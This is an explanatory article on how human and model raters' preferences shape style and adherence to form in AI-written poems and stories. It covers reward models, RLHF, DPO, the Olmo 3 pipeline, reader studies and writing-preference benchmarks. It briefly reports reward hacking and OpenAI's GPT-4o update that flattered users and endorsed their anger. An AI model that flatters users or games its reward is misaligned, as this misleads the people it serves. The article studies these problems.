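# How rater preference shapes style and adherence to form in AI creative writing

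## How approval of writing becomes a training signal

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer requests. All later training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT.

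Much of post-training relies on raters' approval. Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they show a rater two answers and adjust the model to make answers like the one the rater picks more likely. Developers can usually check the pick against some fact when the answer is a sum or a piece of code, but rarely when it is a poem. The model's poetry therefore depends heavily on who the raters are and how strongly training pushes the model toward their picks.

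Rater approval affects both style and adherence to form in creative writing, and a text can do well on one and badly on the other. Style includes diction, tone, imagery and habits of construction. Adherence to form means following the rules of the requested form, such as writing fourteen lines for a sonnet. A rater may enjoy a warm and fluent poem without noticing that it breaks the rules of its form, and training will then reinforce both the warmth and the rule-breaking.

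The recipe that most developers still vary goes back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a user types "write a limerick about a baker". A limerick is a five-line comic poem in which the first, second and fifth lines share one rhyme and the shorter third and fourth lines share another.

A base model might continue the user's prompt with "write a haiku about a butcher", because lines like the user's often appear in lists of classroom exercises. That continuation is plausible but doesn't help the user. Developers first address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with example answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, as it earlier predicted web pages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning on ideal responses written by humans or existing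 models.

After SFT, the model will produce a limerick. But SFT trains the model to imitate every example equally, so it cannot teach that one limerick is better than another. To teach that, developers sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a rater to choose between them. Suppose limerick A has clean rhymes and a tired joke about dough, while limerick B has a surprising last line and one imperfect rhyme. The rater chooses A. The prompt, the two limericks and the rater's label form a preference pair.

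Each pair records which answer the rater chose, but not why. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on the subject, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be bad. Many labelling interfaces let raters express a degree of preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to "A over B" before training. The method still works despite these losses because judging writing is much easier than producing it. For example, someone who couldn't write a passable limerick can still tell which of two is funnier.

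### From choices to scores

One choice about one baker is of little use by itself. Developers collect many thousands of pairs and train a second network, the reward model, to read a prompt and an answer and return a single number that predicts approval. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

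Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, raters are predicted to split evenly. If A scores 1 point higher, they are predicted to prefer it 73% of the time, and a 2-point lead raises this to 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. During training, the reward model's loss on each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model scores the chosen limerick one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the chosen limerick one point lower, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction is larger.

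The formula puts all answers to a prompt on one scale. Some readers want a neat joke and others want a strange one, but a single score can only average their preferences, weighted by how many of each group happened to do the rating.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to raise its score. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the probabilities so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. Developers do not normally let this run free. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build preference data, gives the standard objective, which one can write as:

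maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This objective maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the starting model, usually the SFT model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the new model writes. If training has made a particular limerick ten times as probable as before, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty for that limerick is 0.23 reward points. A smaller β lets the model move further from π_ref to gain reward.

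The penalty for departing from the starting model is needed because the reward model imitates people's choices imperfectly. A language model trained only to maximise the score can drift towards text that scores well because of the reward model's errors, a problem known as reward hacking. The penalty does not fully preserve the starting model's variety, because even the exact optimum of the objective favours higher-scoring text.

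Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each score with β times the log ratio from the KL charge, so that the model's own change in probability serves as the score. The training maximises:

log sigmoid(β log[π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)]),

where A is the chosen answer and B the rejected one. Suppose that training has doubled the probability of limerick A and halved that of limerick B. With β at 0.1, the implied preference for A is still only about 53%, so the training goes on pushing the two apart. The rater's taste enters the model either way. With DPO there is no intermediate scorer for anyone to inspect.

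### Who does the approving

The human feedback in RLHF often comes from a person reading two poems with some care. Lambert describes how laboratories buy preference labels from specialist firms, under detailed written instructions. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data wasted. He writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. Some raters are experts in a stricter sense, because a developer or researcher recruits them for their skill in what they judge. For a limerick, that would mean a poet or an editor.

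Users also rate answers. Some applications occasionally have them choose the better of two answers shown side by side, and many put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. This feedback is easy to collect and comes from people who wanted the answer, but they give it quickly and without instructions.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when such clicks enter training. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Its early assessment was that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably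 amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This is a developer's account of its own mistake, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, which included fresher data and the handling of user memory. Before launch, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but several expert testers thought it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI went with the users, a decision it later called wrong, and so used approval both as a reward in training and as evidence that the training had worked.

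The rater is increasingly another language model. Song traces a shift from human labels to model judges, which are cheaper and easier to run at scale, and lists their known biases towards longer answers, whichever answer comes first, and text from their own family of models. Lambert writes that the balance of human and model labels behind the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

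### A documented pipeline: Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, provides the best view of a current pipeline because it publishes its models together with their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think models reason at length before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

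The SFT stage for the Instruct models used about 2.15 million prompts, some 300,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The team replaced existing answers from older models with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so even at this stage the Instruct models were learning to write largely from other models.

The preference labels came from two main sources, and neither was a human rater. Most simply, the team had a large model, Qwen3 32B, and a tiny one from the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, answer the same prompt, and it marked the large model's answer as chosen. Nobody compared the two texts. For the Think models this rule supplied all the pairs. For the Instruct models the team added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged: four models from a pool of about twenty each wrote an answer, and the best of the four became the chosen answer and the worst the rejected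 one. GPT-4.1 was itself in the pool of writers, which leaves room for the family bias that Song describes. (A smaller set of multi-turn conversations followed the large-over-small rule as well, in part with GPT-4o set over GPT-3.5.)

If the baker's limerick had been among these prompts, its "preferred" version might have earned that label because a larger model wrote it. Model size is a reasonable guide to quality overall, but using it to label pairs also rewards any other trait that separates large models from small ones. Ettinger and colleagues measured one such trait, length. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the large-over-small pairs favored longer answers to a similar degree. The team therefore discarded chat pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. The labels could also reward a habit of imagery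 or a fondness for tidy endings, which would be much harder to filter out.

One of the team's experiments shows that the model improves because of the contrast between the answers. Further SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered the average benchmark score of a development version of the 7B Think model from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, paired with the weak model's, raised it to 72.9.

People did influence Olmo 3, but later and more informally. Staff ran "vibe tests", in which they read candidate models' answers to a set of questions, and used their impressions to help choose which version to release. They almost always preferred the more concise models and accepted lower scores on some benchmarks to get them.

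### Rewards that need no rater

The last stage of the Olmo 3 pipeline relies heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer and the reward does not depend on whether anyone likes it. For mathematics problems, the program compares the result with a known solution, and for code it runs tests. For instructions with checkable constraints, it returns 1 if the answer satisfies every constraint and 0 otherwise.

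Such constraints can apply to a poem. Lambert uses the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A program can check that rule immediately, but it can't judge the poem's quality. Lambert also shows how to turn the rule into a preference pair by asking a model for the poem with and without the constraint, then labeling the version that obeys it as chosen. A model can therefore learn a formal rule through DPO as well as RLVR, if someone builds preference pairs around it.

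For each prompt, the Olmo 3 algorithm samples eight answers and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If three of eight limericks pass a check for five lines and an AABBA rhyme scheme, the average reward is 0.375. Each passing limerick then gets a push of +0.625, whether it is dull or brilliant, and each failing one gets a push of −0.375. When all eight pass or all eight fail, the algorithm drops the group because there is no difference to learn from.

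Most requests for creative writing have no such check, and for open-ended chat the Olmo 3 team went back to using approval as the reward. Qwen3 32B scored each answer between 0 and 1. The team's published judging instructions list creativity alongside helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The team also dropped the KL penalty from this stage and reported that training stayed stable without it. As a result, only the DPO stage of Olmo 3 pulls the model towards the one it started from.

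A model can get better at obeying checkable rules while getting worse at winning approval. When Ettinger and colleagues trained on checkable instructions alone, the model's compliance rose but its scores fell on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. Mixing in the judged chat prompts prevented the drop. A longer run of the mixed training on the 32B Think model later raised its score on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar constraints, from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. These benchmarks cover general instructions and chat, so they are at best indirect evidence about limericks.

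### The terms of verse

Whether a program can check a poem depends on what the poem's form requires. Metre is the regular pattern of stressed and unstressed syllables in a line, and its repeating unit is the foot. An iambic foot is an unstressed syllable followed by a stressed one, as in "the bread". An anapaestic foot has two unstressed syllables before the stressed one, as in "in the shop". Five iambic feet make a line of iambic pentameter, such as "The baker wakes before the morning light." A rhyme scheme gives each line a letter, and lines with the same letter rhyme. A quatrain is a four-line stanza, often rhyming ABAB or AABB.

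| Form | Lines | Rhyme | Metre or count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 14 | Shakespearean: ABAB CDCD EFEF GG; Petrarchan: ABBAABBA, then six lines on new rhymes | Iambic pentameter |
| Limerick | 5 | AABBA | Mostly anapaestic; three stresses in lines 1, 2 and 5, two in lines 3 and 4 |
| Haiku | 3 | None | 5, 7 and 5 syllables in the usual English version |
| Villanelle | 19: five stanzas of three lines and a quatrain | Two rhymes throughout; lines 1 and 3 return in turn as refrains and together end the poem | Often iambic pentameter |
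| Blank verse | Any number | None | Iambic pentameter |
| Free verse | Any number | No regular scheme | No regular metre |

A program can easily count lines, but checking rhyme requires information about pronunciation, which English spelling often doesn't show, and checking metre requires judging where the stresses fall. Poets also break the rules on purpose. They substitute one foot for another or use a near-rhyme, and many who write haiku in English ignore the syllable count. Shakespeare's Sonnet 99 has fifteen lines and Sonnet 126 has twelve, so a program that required fourteen would reject both.

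## What readers and raters prefer in poems and stories

A rater may pick one limerick over another because they enjoyed it more on a first reading, because they recognised skill, such as a line that scans well or a rhyme that sets up the joke, or because they think it would hold up on rereading. These judgements often differ. A reader can enjoy a greeting-card verse at once but find nothing in it to come back to, or admire how a difficult poem works without liking it. Since a preference pair doesn't include the rater's reasons, training treats all of these as the same approval.

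Most experiments on AI poems and stories measure how much readers enjoy a piece on first reading, and include some questions about skill. The results depend heavily on who the readers are.

### Famous poets against ChatGPT

The best-known result comes from Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They chose ten English-language poets: Chaucer, Shakespeare, the seventeenth-century satirist Samuel Butler, Byron, Walt Whitman, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot, Allen Ginsberg, Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky. They took five poems by each from an online database. Hedrih (2025) notes in *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* that they avoided the poets' most popular work. They then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five, whatever their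 quality.

In the first experiment, 1,634 people in the United States each saw ten poems, five by one poet and five imitations of that poet, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, which over 16,340 guesses is too far below 50% to be luck. The five poems they least often judged to be human work were all by human poets.

In the second experiment, another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm, imagery, originality, wit and overall quality. According to Nature Asia's press release on the paper, one group was told that a human had written the poems, another that an AI had, and a third was told nothing about the author. The third group preferred the AI poems. Porter and Machery write that people rated these poems higher "across all metrics", and they highlight rhythm and beauty in their abstract. Because the AI poems scored higher on every quality,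 the ratings probably reflect one general impression of the poem more than 14 separate judgements. People who thought they were reading AI poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, regardless of who had actually written them.

Porter and Machery's explanation is that the AI poems were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses, they wrote that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. They expected to prefer human poetry, so they guessed that humans wrote the poems they liked and that AI wrote the ones that confused them. Porter and Machery add that difficulty is part of the human poems' appeal, because such poems reward study. The participants had no reason to study the poems, and 90.4% read poetry a few times a year or less.

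### Replies to the study

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepts this explanation but objects to the word "indistinguishable". He read all fifty imitations and found hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase among them. In one Ginsberg imitation, for example, art is a beacon of hope that "helps us to cope and to cope". The one arguable exception he allows is a Chaucer imitation about a greedy merchant who repents.

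ChatGPT's poems were as limited in form as in ideas. Davis set aside one "Chaucer" poem because ChatGPT had merely copied lines from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, 42 were in four-line stanzas, five were Shakespearean sonnets and two were couplets. He proposes attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of quatrains rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule correctly identifies about 88% of ChatGPT's poems and about 88% of the human poems. Readers could therefore have identified most of the poems by form alone. Davis suspects that they would have scored very high after seeing five examples of each kind, though the experiment did not test this.

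*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of how readers receive Czech AI poetry, cites a related analysis by Xin (2024). Xin concluded that AI poems in English were flawless in syntax and rhythm but lacked emotional and thematic depth.

Davis also questions the choice of poets. He thinks that, except possibly for Chaucer, they did not write for mass appeal, and that Tennyson, Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have done better. He notes that four of the five real Chaucer poems were in the original Middle English, which few modern readers can follow without help. One Dickinson imitation also opened with a whole stanza by Dickinson herself, beginning "Hope is the thing with feathers". These few poems out of a hundred cannot account for the whole result, but they do bias the comparison in favour of the AI poems.

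Other replies to the study concern its readers. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist with a master's degree in experimental poetics, easily got every answer right on an online quiz made from the study's poems. She argued on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University that the poetry that experts admire is often obscure and not especially pleasant to read, because it is meant to defy expectations. She suggested that RLHF steers models away from such poetry, since developers do not usually select raters for their expertise. A poetry professor quoted in the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* thought the readers' preference might simply be a matter of taste.

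Porter and Machery found that participants who reported more experience with poetry were no better at guessing whether a poem was written by a human or an AI. But the sample had so few regular readers of poetry that we can conclude little about experts from this. The gap between popular and expert taste is not new. Davis recalls *Practical Criticism* (1929), in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen unsigned poems. Some students praised bombast by Alfred Noyes and disliked a sonnet by John Donne.

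### Does a poem please because it is easy?

If readers prefer plain poems because they can follow them, help with understanding a poem should make them enjoy it more. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026) offers a test of this, an experiment in which people did a close reading of poems, some of them with AI-written interpretations available. Inexperienced readers who saw one interpretation gave the poems an average enjoyment score of 5.96, against 5.36 for those without help. Experienced readers' averages were 5.86 with one interpretation and 5.63 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

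This fits Porter and Machery's account: novices may dislike a poem partly because they don't know how to begin interpreting it. One clear interpretation seems to have made the poem more enjoyable for inexperienced readers, but those who saw several scored 5.33, no higher than those who saw none. This suggests that reader approval may not reward ambiguity, which many critics value in poetry.

### Haiku by newer models

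Davis's rule works because the forms ChatGPT used most often identified its poems. Haiku have less room for such clues. Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, had six language models write Japanese haiku and kept only those with the 5-7-5 pattern and a suitable seasonal word. The pattern counts morae, units of timing that do not always match syllables. The final set had 72 AI haiku, twelve from each model, and twelve by people who had won prizes in recent contests. Each of 144 students at Japanese universities judged six AI haiku from one model and six human ones.

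The students identified the author correctly 49.3% of the time when the AI was GPT-5 and 50.3% when it was Gemini 2.5. They did better with some smaller models, reaching 67% for a version of LLaMA-2 adapted to Japanese. Ratings of AI and human haiku were largely similar, mostly between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. Both scored well for fluency and for sounding like haiku, and lowest for unexpectedness.

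As in the American experiment, students were more likely to think a human had written a poem if they liked it. Oddi and colleagues predicted each student's guess from that student's ratings and scored 0.793 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they used the same ratings to predict whether the guess was correct, they scored 0.505. The students' sense of quality therefore influenced their guesses but didn't help them identify the author.

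The human poems had won prizes, so weak competition probably doesn't explain the similar ratings, although twelve poems is a small sample. The students were not haiku specialists, and those who read or wrote haiku more often did not do consistently better. Oddi and colleagues did not report how much the students agreed with one another. They also had no expert panel, so it is unclear whether a haiku master could easily have told the two groups of poems apart.

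### What experts notice

The lay–expert gap appeared in machine poetry years before ChatGPT. In 2018 Jey Han Lau and colleagues presented Deep-speare, a neural network trained to write sonnet quatrains. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, could barely tell its quatrains from published ones, but a literary expert judged them weak in readability and emotion. Deep-speare had no preference training, so a poem can pass with lay readers on metre and rhyme alone.

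Later work on stories produced the same split. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) collected studies that seemed to contradict one another. In one, Chakrabarty and other colleagues (2024) used 48 stories, twelve from *The New Yorker* and 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Three experts, who were writing professors, literary agents or trained authors, judged each story on 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity, and the human stories passed far more of them. In another, six critics and editors judged film synopses without knowing who wrote them, and ranked those of the Spanish novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's. But 68 business students rated synopses by a small fine-tuned model above those by average writers.

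Marco and colleagues then asked what each reader was responding to. They measured 17 features of every text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in sentiment. For each of 101 readers, they trained a program to predict which of two texts that reader would rate higher, and checked which features the program relied on. The readers fell into two groups. The mostly lay group gave weight to readability and richness of language, while the mostly expert group gave more to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and the movement of feeling through the story.

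The grouping is plausible, but the data behind it are uneven. Two-thirds of the readers were the business students, and only thirteen were critics or professional writers. The lay readers and the critics also judged different texts on different scales. The human competitors were professionals in both expert studies but average writers for the students, so some of the apparent difference in taste could come from the material.

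### The same pairs before lay and expert readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, avoided this problem by showing the same pairs to both kinds of reader. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, who produced 150 excerpts of up to 450 words, each imitating one of 50 acclaimed authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from the same instructions, which included twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content.

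The writers then served as expert readers alongside 516 college-educated lay readers, but never judged their own work. No reader knew which excerpts came from a model. For each pair, readers chose the better-written excerpt and, in a separate task, the one closer in style to a passage by the real author. The team later fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors and repeated the comparison. They collected 10,920 judgements in total.

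| Readers and question | AI chosen, prompting only | AI chosen, after fine-tuning | Agreement (kappa), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 27% | 58% | 0.41, 0.67 |
| Lay readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% | 0.08, 0.12 |
| Experts, closeness of style | 29% | 74% | 0.58, 0.54 |
| Lay readers, closeness of style | 51% | 80% | 0.10, 0.26 |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results mainly as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. When experts judged quality after fine-tuning, the odds of picking the AI text were 1.87 times the odds of picking the human one. In a choice between two texts, this ratio is the square of the odds of picking the AI text, so 1.87 corresponds to the 58% they also report. The percentages for prompting alone are converted from their odds ratios in the same way.

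Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Experts often agreed with one another, while lay readers hardly did. The lay preference for AI prose before fine-tuning was thus a slight shared tendency among widely varying personal tastes. Training can still pick up this tendency, because a reward model trained on many such votes would average out the personal tastes and keep the shared preference. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 57% preference is a score gap of about 0.3 points.

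Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analyse the reasons readers gave, using the same 28 experts and a smaller group of 131 lay judges. Before fine-tuning, at least two of three experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs. This figure is higher than the individual choices would suggest because majority voting magnifies a shared preference, so it is not separate confirmation.

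Lay judges tended to reward writing that "flows well" or is easy to follow. They called passages moving or beautiful without saying how the writer achieved this. One, comparing two imitations of David Foster Wallace, complained of unbearably long sentences, though long sentences are a hallmark of Wallace's prose. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79 for lay judges, and quoted the text more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, how an image worked or a character's motives, and they marked passages down for overwriting and for explaining too much. Training may not explain all of the difference, because the two groups were also paid differently. Experts earned $75 for judging ten pairs on quality, while lay readers in the larger study earned about $15 an hour.

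### Do raters prefer the conventional?

Results after fine-tuning make it harder to conclude that lay readers prefer conventional writing, experts prefer unusual writing, and models trained on lay readers' approval will therefore write conventionally.

To fine-tune GPT-4o, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the authors' books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, leaving out the passages the human writers had imitated. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, then trained it to write the passage from the description. This supervised fine-tuning on literary prose used no preference labels and cost a median of $81 per author. Afterwards, experts chose the model's excerpts more often than those of their fellow writers.

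Part of the reason seems to be that fine-tuning removed the model's usual style. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts were much less likely to choose an excerpt that Pangram flagged, and the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of that link. After fine-tuning, the share explained by clichés was too small to distinguish from zero. Lay readers did not mark down detectable excerpts even before fine-tuning. So the experts' initial dislike of AI prose was partly a dislike of one recognisable style, although clichés explain only a modest part of it.

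The lay results also conflict with the simple account, in which lay readers want only plain, familiar prose. Training a model to sound like Han Kang or Marilynne Robinson raised its share of lay readers' votes on quality from 57% to 70%. In one pair of Robinson imitations, a lay reader and an expert both chose the fine-tuned version, but for different reasons. The lay reader called it very poetic and quoted an image of a berry, while the expert praised the rhythm that repeated phrasing gave to one sentence.

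The evidence for this counter-case includes only 30 excerpts from fine-tuned GPT-4o models, one for each author. The human competitors were imitating other people's styles, so the result does not show that experts would prefer a model to a writer working in their own voice. No reader compared a prompted excerpt with a fine-tuned one. Fluent imitation can also be conventional, since it follows a pattern that an admired author has already set.

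Experts also worried that they had judged too quickly. A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the 28 discussed their choices in interviews, where they learned that they had sometimes preferred a model's work. One admitted looking "primarily for just readability" and wondered whether that had favoured easier writing over something newer. These interviews are the closest the experiment came to measuring value on rereading, but they are weak evidence because the experts were also reacting to the news of who had written the excerpts.

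### Readers and annotators

Few of these readers resemble the people who label training data. Porter and Machery's participants compared ChatGPT's poems with poems by Plath and Eliot, whereas annotators usually compare two model answers. The participants' preference for plain AI verse over difficult human verse does not show which of two plain AI poems they would choose. Testing annotators for typicality bias, a preference for familiar text beyond what its quality explains, requires pairs of texts that are similar in quality but differ in familiarity.

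Raters also judge under different conditions. Developers may instruct professional annotators to value accuracy or brevity, so the annotators' choices reflect more than their own taste. A user who asked for a birthday poem may care mainly that it mentions the right name. Chakrabarty and colleagues required every reader to justify each choice in two or three sentences with evidence from the text, which probably encouraged closer reading than a thumbs-up button does.

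## What reward models learn about good writing

During RLHF, a poem or story can only earn reward for qualities that the reward model has learned to detect from raters' past choices.

Researchers test a reward model on pairs of texts for which they know people's preference. The model scores each text without access to that preference, and it is right if the preferred text gets the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Researchers can give the same test to a general-purpose chatbot by showing it both texts and asking which is better. They call the chatbot a zero-shot judge because it has had no examples of the task or training for it.

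Even an ideal reward model would score below 100% accuracy if the labels were individual votes. If 57% of readers prefer text A to text B, a model that always picks the majority's favourite matches only 57% of the votes. Test designers therefore try to keep only pairs with a clear winner.

### Telling original writing from competent writing

Reward models reach about 95% on RewardBench, a standard test that emphasises unsafe answers, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models judge between two texts when neither has these faults. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, from fiction and poetry to advertising copy and product manuals.

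Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed about 15% that had serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or that ignored the request. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant original and good enough to publish. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different. In English, the median score was 3 for preferred texts and 2 for rejected ones, so the typical pair tests whether a model can tell original writing from competent but predictable writing.

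Most models could barely do this. Four reward models that return only a score averaged 52.7%, and fourteen zero-shot judges, all from around 2025, averaged 53.9%. The best result, 81.8%, came from a generative reward model, which writes its reasoning before giving a verdict.

That 81.8% is one model's score in one language. The same model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, got 73.3% in Chinese, and the six results for the three reasoning models average about 65%. One of the six is 50.3%. Meanwhile RM-Mistral-7B, which only returns a score, was right on 62.6% of the English pairs, about the same as a reasoning model twice its size. One of the other score-only models, AceMath, was built to judge mathematics. Leaving it out raises the score-only average only to about 54%. (Its English results also match those of a different reward model in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.)

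WritingPreferenceBench provides little evidence about poetry. Its published percentages imply that it has only about 25 pairs of English poems and 11 of Chinese ones. Ying and colleagues take large swings in accuracy between genres as a sign that models learn brittle rules for each genre, and one of the low scores they stress is AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, or two pairs out of eleven. Random guessing would do that badly about once in thirty attempts, and the study reports more than 300 genre scores, so this one could be due to chance.

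Some results are too far below 50% to be luck. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on only 42.0% of the 600 Chinese pairs. Its choices must have depended on some feature of the texts, and the annotators tended to prefer the text with less of that feature.

### What a Reddit vote measures

Reward models predict readers' choices much better when they are trained on choices from the same readers. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) took its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with almost 19 million subscribers. Users post ideas for stories, other users reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. The dataset has 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

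Raw vote counts are a poor measure of preference because stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the story with more votes was posted later. Each story needed at least ten votes, and the two counts had to differ by at least 25%. Even then, the longer story won in 65% of pairs, so the team discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

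These filters made a large difference. A small reward model trained without the timing rule levelled off at about 65% on the test, although it had far more training pairs. Another, trained without the length correction, reached about 70% but strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

The best reward model trained on the filtered pairs, a score-only model built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, picked the winning story 78% of the time. A Llama model of the same size without this training picked the winner 58% of the time, and the best zero-shot judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 73% of the time.

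The trained models learned what readers of that forum upvote. Fein and colleagues read fifty of the pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. Losing stories often felt dry, and some had confusing plots or odd diction. Grammatical errors generally did not distinguish winning stories from losing ones.

But upvotes don't compare stories directly, since someone who votes for one story may never have read the other. They may also vote to encourage the writer or because the story was easy to find. Fein and colleagues cite research that links upvoting partly to social motives such as altruism, and reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Upvotes probably come closest to measuring enjoyment on a first reading, and are little guide to whether a story would still seem good when reread.

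The team also tested whether this preference carries over to AI stories. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the reward model ranked the stories for each prompt. Crowd workers chose the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices did no better than chance. The 16-point gap is modest for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. It may be small partly because the crowd workers were lay readers, who often disagree with one another about AI prose.

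### Picking one story from four

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a test with 1,133 items, each containing a story premise, one preferred story and three rejected ones. A model must rank the preferred story first, so chance is 25%. GPT-4o did best among existing models, with 66.3%. Among existing reward models, ArmoRM led with 49.7%, two well-known Skywork models scored 31.0% and 32.7%, and another scored only 14.9%. The team also trained its own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs, and the better of its two versions reached 75.0%.

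These figures look lower than LitBench's because picking one story from four is harder than picking one from two. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough conversion. If the preferred story scores d points higher than each of three equally weak rivals, it comes first with probability e^d / (e^d + 3), and it would beat just one of them with probability e^d / (e^d + 1). On that assumption, GPT-4o's 66.3% corresponds to about 86% when choosing between two stories, StoryReward's 75.0% to 90%, and the better Skywork model's 32.7% to 59%.

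The high converted figures may partly reflect how the stories were labeled. Four language models scored the AI stories. If the resulting rankings broadly agreed, the team used the majority ranking, subject to a human check. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. A high score on StoryRMB therefore partly measures agreement with other language models. GPT-4o was not one of the four scorers, but it wrote some of the candidate stories.

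Existing reward models did much worse on items where a person wrote the preferred story and AI wrote the rejected ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that these models tend to favour AI prose. If so, training a story model on the reward models' scores pushes it away from the human writing that the annotators preferred.

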